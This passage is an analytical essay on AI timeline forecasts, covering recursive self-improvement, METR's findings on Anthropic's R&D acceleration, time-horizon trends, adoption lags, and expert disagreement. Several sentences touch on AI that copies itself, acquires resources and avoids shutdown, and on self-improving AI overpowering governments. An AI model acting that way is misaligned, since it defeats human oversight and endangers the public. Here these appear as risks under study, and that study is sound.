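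The strength of the loop depends partly on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists measure this with a number, *r*. Doubling research effort multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2 to the power *r*. Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling the software's efficiency also doubles research effort. If *r* is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one. If *r* is below 1, discoveries get harder faster than research effort grows, and progress slows.

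*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, concluded from past research that feedback could overcome these diminishing returns. It considers a stage at which AI runs the entire development cycle, from choosing questions to testing new systems, whereas Naam used data from the present, when people still do much of that work. The feedback loop may become much stronger as people leave it, so present data could be a poor guide, although nobody has observed a fully automated loop.

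Naam also made his calculation about two months before METR's report on Anthropic. If AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, as the AI Futures Project inferred from that report, each unit of improvement in the simplified example would return about 0.4 units. The loop would still fall short of sustaining itself, but by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 5 to 10.

Naam has since questioned how much METR's finding matters. He thinks much of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it, though their analysis did not settle how much AI contributed. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a post by an OpenAI employee, notes that staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised similar doubts in a personal capacity. METR was confident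 that training compute wasn't the cause, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

The other leading companies show less sign of acceleration. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) (roughly, "OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own"). OpenAI's specialists also said that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, though one who works on the first stage of training credited an agent with suggesting important ideas.

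Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) ("Google announces self-improving AI. The company's own report sees no acceleration") reports that Google DeepMind's index of model quality, built from 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, up from 0.091. This 30% increase was not statistically significant, so the data are consistent with either a modest speed-up or none, though a doubling would presumably have been easier to detect. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and compute.

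The same article reports that agents handled 11.9% of code changes by themselves in September, up from 7.5% in April. People had to contribute to the rest, and they remained central to choosing research directions and working out why training had gone wrong.

Google's leaders have described its progress in AI differently. In October, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting to get onto the "treadmill" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. That same month, chief executive Sundar Pichai said Google was "pretty far from the end state", according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* (2026). At the end of November, Google DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement for the lab's faster progress, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind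 chief* (2026).

Kavukcuoglu may have been describing a real change, since the lab had released three more models after the October report. But an executive trying to win customers back from rivals has reasons to make such a remark, and Mint's account of the interview includes no measurement to support it. The October report was based on figures, so it is better evidence about Google's position in early autumn. The report and OpenAI's index don't contradict METR, because Anthropic may be ahead of the others in using AI for research, but they make it harder to treat Anthropic's pace as typical of the industry.

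### Toby Ord's reasons for 2038

Toby Ord also doubts that recursive self-improvement will set off an intelligence explosion, although he finds the possibility credible. When Wiblin interviewed him in July 2026, he gave several reasons why transformative AI could easily be more than a decade away.

One reason to think transformative AI may be further off is that nobody knows what kind of discovery is still missing. Companies may be able to reach very advanced AI by "hill climbing", making small changes to existing designs and keeping those that help. Ord thinks current models may be able to do this, in which case progress could be explosive. But progress may instead depend on rare creative ideas, such as connectionism, the idea of producing intelligence from networks of simple units, and he thinks AI hasn't yet shown it can produce ideas like that.

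Naam accepts that AI is already superhuman in the most formal parts of mathematics, where an AI-generated proof has resolved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem. Ord points out that mathematicians also decide which questions are interesting and invent theories in which to ask new ones. Before Claude Shannon created information theory, for example, nobody could state its problems. The distinction isn't sharp, though. Ord was impressed that AI had disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős by connecting two areas that nobody had known were related, which looks like more than hill climbing.

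Ord also suspects that models are less capable than they seem. Developers train them to give answers that users find convincing, and he expects at least one blatant error in every hour of conversation, plus others that a non-specialist would miss. Productivity measures may also be misleading. A researcher who hands a four-hour task to an AI model gets the result but not the understanding that comes from doing the work, and may have fewer good ideas later because of this.

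Some economic models of AI improving itself predict "singular" growth, in which capability heads towards infinity by a fixed date. Ord's paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this can happen only if the generation time, the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes, rapidly approaches zero.

If the first round of improvement takes six months, the second three, the third a month and a half, and so on, infinitely many rounds would fit into a single year. But if every round takes at least three months, perhaps because the company has to train a new model, only four can fit. Each of the four could still be bigger than the last, so growth might be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. Such a minimum would rule out the most extreme predictions, but four rounds of growing improvements in a year could still change the world.

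Ord's doubts make him think an early arrival is less likely, but he told Wiblin that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

### Adoption and adaptation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that the change will take decades. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis by Second Thoughts, sets out the stages they expect. Researchers first invent a method, such as a new way to train models. Companies then turn it into products, and people and firms begin to use them. Finally, organisations change their procedures, structures and rules to make full use of the technology, a stage the essay calls diffusion.

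The later stages also hold back the earlier ones, because developers have to learn from real use. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, could learn everything it needed by playing chess against itself on a computer, and within a few hours it was better than any human. Self-driving cars have to go out on the road, where mistakes are dangerous and trials take time. Waymo's took about two decades to develop, and when Second Thoughts published its analysis in 2025, they still weren't available to customers on freeways or in snow.

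Narayanan and Kapoor think much valuable work is more like driving than chess. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's own checks but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Firms also keep useful knowledge secret, or never write it down. By August 2024, 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

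Second Thoughts also discusses a reply from people who expect transformative AI soon. AI can learn to write code largely in the lab, and a system that became extremely good at coding might develop general skills, such as planning, that would help it master other work with less feedback. The argument for slow progress is therefore weakest in software and AI research, where companies can test many results automatically.

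Narayanan (2026) restated the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference. He said that the final stage, which he called "adaptation", takes decades and had barely begun even in software engineering. His main example was the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced their steam engines with electric ones and kept everything else the same, which brought little benefit. They took 40 years to learn to rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line, with new ways of training and hiring workers.

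Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. The case for slow adoption therefore depends partly on the case for a weak feedback loop. He added that no milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. But if self-improving AI could develop new weapons or overpower governments, as Ajeya Cotra fears, it could do so without companies reorganising first.

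In another 2026 interview, Narayanan gave the political scientist Yascha Mounk an example of slow adaptation. He said that AI already writes most code, but the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He divides their work into three roughly equal parts, which are deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes checking it and taking responsibility for it. AI has mainly sped up the writing. If AI made the writing instantaneous and changed nothing else, an engineer would finish each project in two thirds of the time, making them only 1.5 times as productive. Narayanan finds that in practice the other two parts have grown to fill some of the time saved.

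Mounk objected that new companies could build around AI from the start, with agents that choose problems and test code. Existing firms may need someone to blame when a system fails, but that might reflect how they work today more than a permanent need. The objection is somewhat persuasive over ten or twenty years but less so over two or three, because even a company run largely by AI has to deal with customers, courts and regulators that will change at their own pace.

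Ege Erdil explained his median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, published by Epoch AI in April 2025. He doubted that automated researchers could set off explosive AI progress through better software alone, because they would also need more compute for experiments. He also thought AI lacked many of the abilities that remote jobs require, including working coherently on long projects.

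The point about long projects has weakened as the time horizons METR measures have grown. Erdil's argument about compute is harder to judge, because METR's finding of no serious bottleneck covers only the next 12 months and a later shortage would still fit his forecast.

### Interest rates

If transformative AI were close, investors would have good reason to act on it, and some economists have looked for signs of this in bond prices. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that expecting transformative AI should raise long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect AI to make them much richer soon, or to kill them, have less reason to save, so lenders would demand higher returns.

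In a standard formula, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus the product of their expected consumption growth and a number for how strongly they prefer steady consumption over time. If impatience is 1% a year and the multiplier is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%. If people were certain that growth would be 30%, the rate would be 31%. An annual risk of extinction would also raise the rate, because it adds to impatience. Long-term real rates were low in early 2023, when the three economists first published the argument, and they concluded from this that markets did not expect transformative AI within the next 30 years.

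In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied US bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple version of the theory, this means investors had lowered their expectations of growth, or had come to think extreme outcomes such as extinction or extraordinary abundance less likely.

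Investors may be wrong about AI, and bond prices may not reflect their expectations very well. If only a few people with little capital expect transformative AI, their trades will barely move the market. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI might save more, which would push rates down. Government borrowing and monetary policy also affect rates for reasons unrelated to AI. Andrews and Farboodi's result also concerns changes in expectations, so yields could have fallen because a new model disappointed investors who still expected a great deal from AI.

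## Why models and reference classes give different years

In August 2026, Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project used the same computer model to estimate when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They had gathered the evidence together, but their median dates were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. They differed much more about how late the event might come. Kokotajlo was 90% confident that it would happen by April 2030, while the date by which Lifland was 90% confident was October 2070.

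Close colleagues can differ this much, so knowing the facts about AI isn't enough to settle on a date. A forecaster also has to choose which event to predict and which part of the past to use as a guide, and these choices can change the answer by decades.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of advanced AI into three stages. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when widely used products and workflows rely on it. Transformation begins when AI measurably changes productivity, jobs, national security or the balance of power between countries.

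Computer scientists usually forecast when AI will reach a given capability, while economists usually forecast when it will transform the economy. A researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Even two people who expect AGI in 2030 can date the transformation decades apart. One who applies the two-to-four-decade lag of factory electrification will say 2050 to 2070, while one who thinks AGI would help firms install and use it might allow three years and say 2033.

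Sarma and colleagues also identify three "cruxes", questions whose answers change the forecast date. The capability crux is whether larger versions of today's AI designs will be enough for AGI. The diffusion crux is how quickly AGI would change the economy. The takeoff crux is how quickly AI would improve after matching human abilities. Typical combinations of answers give the following positions.

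| Position | Main assumptions | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Current designs need only small improvements, AI speeds up AI research, and adoption is fast | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift advocate, nearer end | Scaling keeps working, but researchers also need some new designs | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm shift advocate, sceptical end | Today's neural networks have fundamental limits, so researchers need a different approach | 2050s or later |
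| Economic sceptic | Technical progress may be fast, but barriers to deployment delay its effects | 2040s or later, for economic transformation |

New evidence often fits more than one of these positions, so it doesn't help us choose between them. Optimists and sceptics about scaling both expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so another record score should change few minds. Sarma and colleagues would learn more from seeing whether models trained at a cost of $10 billion or more can handle tasks unlike anything in their training.

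The evidence on adoption is just as ambiguous. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but a study of Danish workers found almost no effect on the labour market through early 2024. Economic sceptics take the Danish result as a sign of slow integration. People who expect rapid diffusion reply that electricity also started slowly, that AI has been taken up much faster, and that AI able to solve its own deployment problems would spread differently.

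### Extending a trend

Extrapolating a trend seems to leave less room for opinion. Kinniment and colleagues put the longest time horizon of public models at 27 hours in November 2026. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when models will have an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is 74 times as long as 27 hours, so the time horizon has to double about 6.2 times. For a project that takes a hundred work-years, it has to double about 12.9 times.

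| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months, September 2028 | 43 months, June 2030 |
| 100 work-years (200,000 hours) | 12.9 | 46 months, September 2030 | 90 months, May 2034 |

The 3.6-month figure is METR's latest estimate, and seven months is the pace it originally reported for 2019 to 2025. Forecasts based on the same measurement range from 2028 to 2034, and no one knows which target matters. Lifland and his co-authors wrote in August that they couldn't tell what time horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

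Kokotajlo's revision in April 2026 involved a guess of this kind. He had thought automated coding would require an 80% time horizon of three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered the requirement to one year. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time of four months. AI Futures Project reports that his median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of data from new models.

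Even a horizon of a year might not mean that AI could do a year of ordinary work. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a 2025 Second Thoughts essay, cites METR's ratings of how messy its original tasks were. The tasks averaged 3.2 on a 16-point scale and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. According to the essay, AI may also improve at different speeds on different kinds of work, as solar panels and wind turbines have become cheaper at different rates.

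The doubling time a forecaster uses depends on how far back they look, because the trend has sped up. Recent data are a better guide than the longer trend if the speedup has a lasting cause, but a worse one if companies are getting a temporary boost.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, argues that the recent speedup in time-horizon growth was temporary. AI companies had recently begun to use much more compute for reinforcement learning. They could multiply that amount quickly only while it was a small share of their total compute, so the author expected the seven-month doubling time to return in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet. The argument could still prove right in 2027, but it has less support than it did early in the year.

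Other forecasters expect the doublings to get faster instead. A person who can manage a two-year project can probably manage a four-year one, so later doublings may require fewer new skills than earlier ones. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time horizon would then reach a hundred work-years in 27 months instead of 46, and would become infinite after 36 months, in November 2029. On a chart of the past few years, this curve is hard to distinguish from a steady exponential. Lifland and his co-authors call disagreement about this curve one of the "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons.

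Errors in the starting figure matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis without treating the human completion times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that large would shift the dates in the table by about four months at the fast pace and eight at the slow one.

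Estimates for individual models are noisier still. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra used the trend to forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and in March Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The 27-hour figure in November was close to her original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

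Increasing the length of tasks AI can complete by a given multiple may also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This easy range may have made earlier progress look faster, but it can't explain the growth since March 2025, when the longest horizon was already about an hour, beyond this range.

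Fithian found that for tasks longer than 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily each time the length doubles, which gives some support to extending the line. But nobody has tested models on thousands of 2,000-hour tasks. More generally, Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that saying how fast AI is improving requires a scale with equal steps, like degrees Celsius, and that no measure of AI capability has them.

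### Base rates

A forecaster who distrusts these trends can ignore the details of current AI and ask how long people have been trying to build AGI. The simplest way to turn that into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. The forecaster starts by treating every success rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely, then adjusts for what has happened so far. After *n* trials without a success, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2).

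Researchers usually date the start of AI as a field to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If each year since then counts as a trial, there have been 70 failures to build AGI, and the chance of failure next year is 71/72. The year after that it is 72/73, and so on up to 80/81 in the tenth year. Multiplying these fractions gives a 71/81 chance of failure in all ten years, so the chance of AGI within ten years is 1 − 71/81, or about 12%. The same calculation doesn't reach 50% until 2097.

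The result depends heavily on the starting date. If the relevant effort began in 2012, when deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) took off, there have been only 14 years of failure, and the chance for the next ten years rises to 40%. Laplace's rule also implies, absurdly, that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to fix the rule in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). He looked at how often researchers had achieved other ambitious goals and chose a first-year chance of roughly 1 in 300. Using this in the calculation above is equivalent to adding 298 failures to the record, and it lowers the chance for the next ten years from 12% to 2.6%. The starting date now hardly matters, since counting from 2012 raises the answer only to 3.1%.

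Davidson also questioned whether each year should count as one trial. A year of AI research in 1960 involved a few dozen people and very weak computers, so it was a much smaller attempt than a year of research today. He therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in total research effort or in the compute used for the largest training run.

As a rough example, suppose training compute doubled every 20 months from 1956 to 2010 and has since grown fourfold a year, the low end of the range that Sarma and colleagues give. There have then been about 64 doublings so far, and another ten years at the current pace would add 20. Laplace's rule applied to doublings gives a 24% chance of AGI in that time, twice the figure for calendar years, because the next ten years would include a larger share of the doublings than of the calendar years.

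Combining several versions, Davidson estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. Versions based on calendar years gave lower estimates than those based on compute. He deliberately left out how capable AI systems had become, so the 8% was a starting point to adjust for other evidence. To move from 8% to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence about 12 times as likely to appear if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. METR's results might be that strong, but a forecaster who starts at 1% would need evidence roughly 100 times as likely.

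### Other comparisons with the past

Economists often group AI with electricity and computers as "general-purpose technologies", which affect almost every industry. This reference class doesn't indicate when AGI will arrive, but it suggests a long delay before AGI transforms the economy. The class includes few cases, and none of them could be distributed over the internet or help its users reorganise around it. It is therefore better used as a warning that the economic transformation could be slow than as a reason to expect AGI itself to be late.

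Past predictions about AI form another reference class. Forecasters have tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years away no matter when they made the prediction, although Sarma and colleagues note that the evidence for this pattern is limited. If the date keeps receding, a new prediction of "20 years" is better evidence of how forecasters make predictions than of when AGI will arrive.

Recent forecasts haven't followed the pattern, however. Between 2020 and early 2026, the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 to 2033, which cut the expected wait from about 50 years to seven. Old failures are a good reason to distrust a forecaster's confidence, but a weaker reason to add a fixed number of years to forecasts that have been getting earlier.

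Forecasters who extrapolate from past economic growth reach very different conclusions depending on how much history they use. Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for about 150 years, through the spread of electricity, cars and computers. On that record, a sudden jump to 30% growth would be extraordinary. Over several thousand years, though, growth has sped up so much that the world economy, which once took centuries to double, now takes a few decades.

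David Roodman, also at Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to this longer history in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In his model a larger economy grows faster, perhaps because it has more people to produce new ideas, and the central projection reaches infinite output around 2047. Roodman read this result as a sign that the long-run trend is unstable rather than as a literal forecast. Growth since the 1970s has been slower than his model would predict. The long history shows that an industrial revolution can change the normal rate of growth, so steady growth since 1870 can't rule out another one, but this history offers little help in choosing between 2030 and 2060.

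Some of these comparisons are compatible because they concern different events. Growth rates and the spread of electricity concern transformation. Laplace's rule can apply to any event, but Davidson used it for AGI. A forecaster could accept his 8% for AGI or expect AGI much sooner, and in either case add a lag for adoption.

### Biological anchors

Other forecasters build a model of how AI develops and estimate each part separately. The best-known early example is the "biological anchors" report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system and when a developer could afford it.

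Nobody could observe how much computation transformative AI would need, so Cotra took estimates from biology. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹. She gave most weight to figures in between, based on the computation needed to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain. She then projected hardware prices, improvements in algorithms and developers' budgets, and reached a median of about 2050.

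The two extremes differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. With compute growing fourfold a year, closing that gap would take 28 years. A forecaster's view of which biological quantity matters can therefore affect the predicted year more than everything they know about chips and budgets.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and computers work so differently that we can infer almost nothing about the resources one needs from those the other uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when AI systems use 20 watts. The computation required depends on the algorithm, and a better one could reduce it enormously. He also pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had compared brains with computers in 1988 and expected human-level machines around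 2010.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that biological anchors are better for setting bounds on AI timelines than for finding an exact date. For instance, if repeating all the computation of evolution would be enough to produce transformative AI, the evolutionary figure gives a rough upper limit. This is a fair defence of the framework, but many readers mainly remembered the 2050 median.

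In 2022, Cotra moved her median earlier, to about 2040, and Sarma and colleagues report that versions of the model using more recent trends give dates around 2030. Algorithms had improved and spending had grown faster than she had assumed. This partly supports Yudkowsky, who had stressed how much depends on algorithms, but the model also made it easy to find and replace the assumptions that had failed.

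### The AI Futures Model

In Cotra's model, AI doesn't help to build better AI. The AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland used, includes this feedback. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company finds a method that gets the same result with half the chips, its effective compute doubles without new hardware.

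In the model, AI gets better at coding and at choosing research directions as effective compute rises. Better coding lets a company run more experiments, and better choices help it learn more from each one. Software then improves faster, which raises effective compute further, and the cycle repeats.

Users must estimate how far extra coding can make up for a shortage of chips, how quickly research judgement improves as effective compute grows, and how fast ideas run out. Depending on these estimates, modelled progress either keeps accelerating or levels off. An August update added the time a company needs to train a new model before it benefits from better software. This made very fast takeoffs less likely, as Toby Ord's argument about generation times would suggest.

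The model also requires an estimate of how much effective compute it would take to automate coding. This estimate was originally based on time horizons. In August the authors added two alternatives, one based on AI companies' revenue and another on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at those companies.

They prefer uplift, and their simplest version of it needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

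Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, delays the date by less than four months, but the starting uplift matters much more. A METR study found uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR believed was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff survey implied an uplift of 4, which was probably too high. With the other two numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 4 gives September 2027, while 1.04 gives spring 2030. The company's programmers are equally productive in both cases, and only the estimate of AI's contribution differs.

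Methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for automated coding, which Lifland and colleagues took as a somewhat encouraging sign. But the same three people chose the inputs, and the methods share the rest of the model. Within three months, METR's report on Anthropic implied a speed-up that they had considered very unlikely, so the agreement had made the forecast look more reliable than it was. A structural model can still help two forecasters find the assumption they disagree about, but they can't use it to settle who is right when no one has measured the quantity.

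### Why discussion leaves forecasters apart

If forecasters disagreed mainly because they knew different things, talking to each other should bring their forecasts closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a study about the risk of catastrophe from AI, not the date of its arrival. It brought together 11 experts in relevant fields who were concerned about the risk and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters.

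Over about eight weeks in 2023, the participants discussed their reasons and searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds. One of the most promising was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

Neither group moved much towards the other. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The researchers calculated that learning the answer to one of the best questions would, on average, narrow this gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point.

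Both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive this century. The sceptics gave a 90% chance of AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly and that catastrophes on this scale are extremely rare. The concerned group gave those precedents less weight because they thought machines more capable than people would be unlike anything in the past. The two groups could therefore understand the same argument and still disagree widely.

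The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so the result may exaggerate how stubborn forecasters usually are. Views about dates also seem easier to change than views about catastrophe, since new evidence about AI progress arrives every few months. METR's report on Anthropic, for example, quickly brought several forecasts forward.

Prior beliefs still affect how much a forecaster learns from such a report. Mowshowitz thought many people's reactions to METR's findings were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing faster progress. Forecasters who had dismissed the companies' statements as marketing had good reason to change their dates a great deal, while those who had believed the statements had less to learn.

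## The case for stating a probability distribution

Toby Ord thinks forecasters who still disagree after hearing each other's reasons should give the other side's view a lot of weight. In an essay that Forethought published in March 2026, he argues that lasting disagreement among experts should leave everyone with "broad" timelines, in which transformative AI could plausibly arrive next year or decades from now. He also thinks people with broad timelines should report the whole distribution, because a single year leaves most of it out.

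### Ord's argument for broad timelines

Ord starts by showing how widely informed people disagree. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he added that something similar would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil's median estimate for when remote work would be automated was 2045. Ord doesn't think either camp is ignoring the evidence, since both have moved their dates earlier as AI has improved.

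Ord then considers disagreement between epistemic peers, people who have equally good evidence and are equally good at judging it. When two peers disagree, each should expect the other to be closer to the truth about half the time. Someone who insists on a narrow range of years is treating it as very unlikely that the peers who disagree are closer to the truth. The experts also come from different fields, and Ord doubts that any one person can judge all the insights and rules of thumb they bring.

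Most of these experts have wide distributions of their own. Daniel Kokotajlo's 80% interval in early 2026 ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord also cites leading estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2023, whose 80% intervals all spanned at least 50 years. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander put the chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He kept some probability for later dates partly because smart people who see AI as a normal technology think such dates are possible.

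Combining wide distributions with different centres gives a wider one. Suppose one forecaster expects transformative AI around 2032 and another around 2048, each with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of six years. If we weight them equally, the mixture has a variance of 100, with 36 from their own uncertainty and 64 from the gap between them, so its standard deviation is ten years. Ord thinks a reasonable choice would be to mix three forecasts that Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil made in 2023, which overlapped a great deal despite their very different medians.

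Ord suspects that much of the public argument over timelines is between people describing different parts of the same distribution. One person says AI could transform the world within a few years, another says it will more likely take 10 to 20, and Ord believes both claims.

Ord's argument works well against a forecast like Amodei's "almost certainly". It doesn't show that people should have "neither short timelines nor long timelines", because a broad distribution can still have an early median. Someone who puts 60% on the next three years and spreads the other 40% over the following century is very uncertain about the date, but still thinks transformative AI is likely within a few years. Peer disagreement is a reason to widen a distribution, but Ord's median of 2038 depends on his reading of the evidence about AI.

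### Whether forecasters are peers

Some philosophers think we should give a peer's view as much weight as our own. Others think that a person who has reasoned better from the same evidence can keep their view, even if they can't prove it. In AI forecasting, it is often unclear whether the people who disagree are peers.

*Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) reports that some forecasters are consistently more accurate than others. That would justify listening to them more, but skill in one field may not carry over to another. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitics, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated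 it, but by less, so a geopolitical record would have been a poor basis for choosing whom to trust. But 18 months of rapid progress makes anyone who tends to expect rapid progress look accurate, whether or not they are right about when transformative AI will arrive.

Some people also know things that others can't check. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR's investigators saw internal data that Anthropic later removed from their report, and concluded that the company's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration. Even an outsider who had read everything public and reasoned perfectly would have known less than METR. That is a reason to give METR's view more weight, but it is hard to say how much. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that readers need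 a lot of guesswork to decide how far to believe findings from private data.

Forecasters also read the same reports and talk to each other, so they tend to err in the same direction. Suppose ten forecasters are equally accurate and any two of their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging their forecasts leaves 55% of the variance of a single forecaster's error (0.5 + 0.5/10). If their errors were independent, averaging would leave only 10%. The average of these ten forecasts is therefore less accurate than the average of two independent ones, which would leave 50%.

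Ord's case for a wide distribution is stronger if experts could all be wrong in the same way, because the true date may then lie outside the range of their opinions. Their agreement on any point would also be weaker evidence than it seems.

### The shift in November 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasts changed quickly enough in 2026 to test the argument. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their timelines hadn't changed much and that better models and evidence had left them "somewhat more confident". On 10 November, they all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, and named METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest reason.

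A sufficiently informative report can justify a shift like this even if one's peers disagree. Experts who made their forecasts in the spring hadn't seen METR's findings, so their disagreement is weak evidence against someone who has. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of a SAR by the end of 2027, which is odds of 1 to 4, and thinks METR's findings are three times as likely if a SAR will arrive by then as if it won't. The odds rise to 3 to 4, or a 43% chance. If the findings are ten times as likely, the odds rise to 10 to 4, or 71%. The disagreement is then about how strong the evidence is, which Anthropic's redactions make hard for the public to judge.

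Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model had already put the acceleration at 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's later figure of 1.9 was higher because it included unreleased models. A forecaster who changed their dates after reading Anthropic's figure, then changed them again by the same amount after reading METR's, may have counted some of the same evidence twice. Mowshowitz, in *AI #194* (2026), thought that some forecasters had changed their dates too much.

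Broad timelines did not prepare the group for what METR found. In August, Eli Lifland's model gave a 10% chance that AI would not automate coding until after October 2070, so its distribution was about as broad as Ord could want. But all of the group's models gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7. Averaging the models would not have helped, because the average would also have been below 4%.

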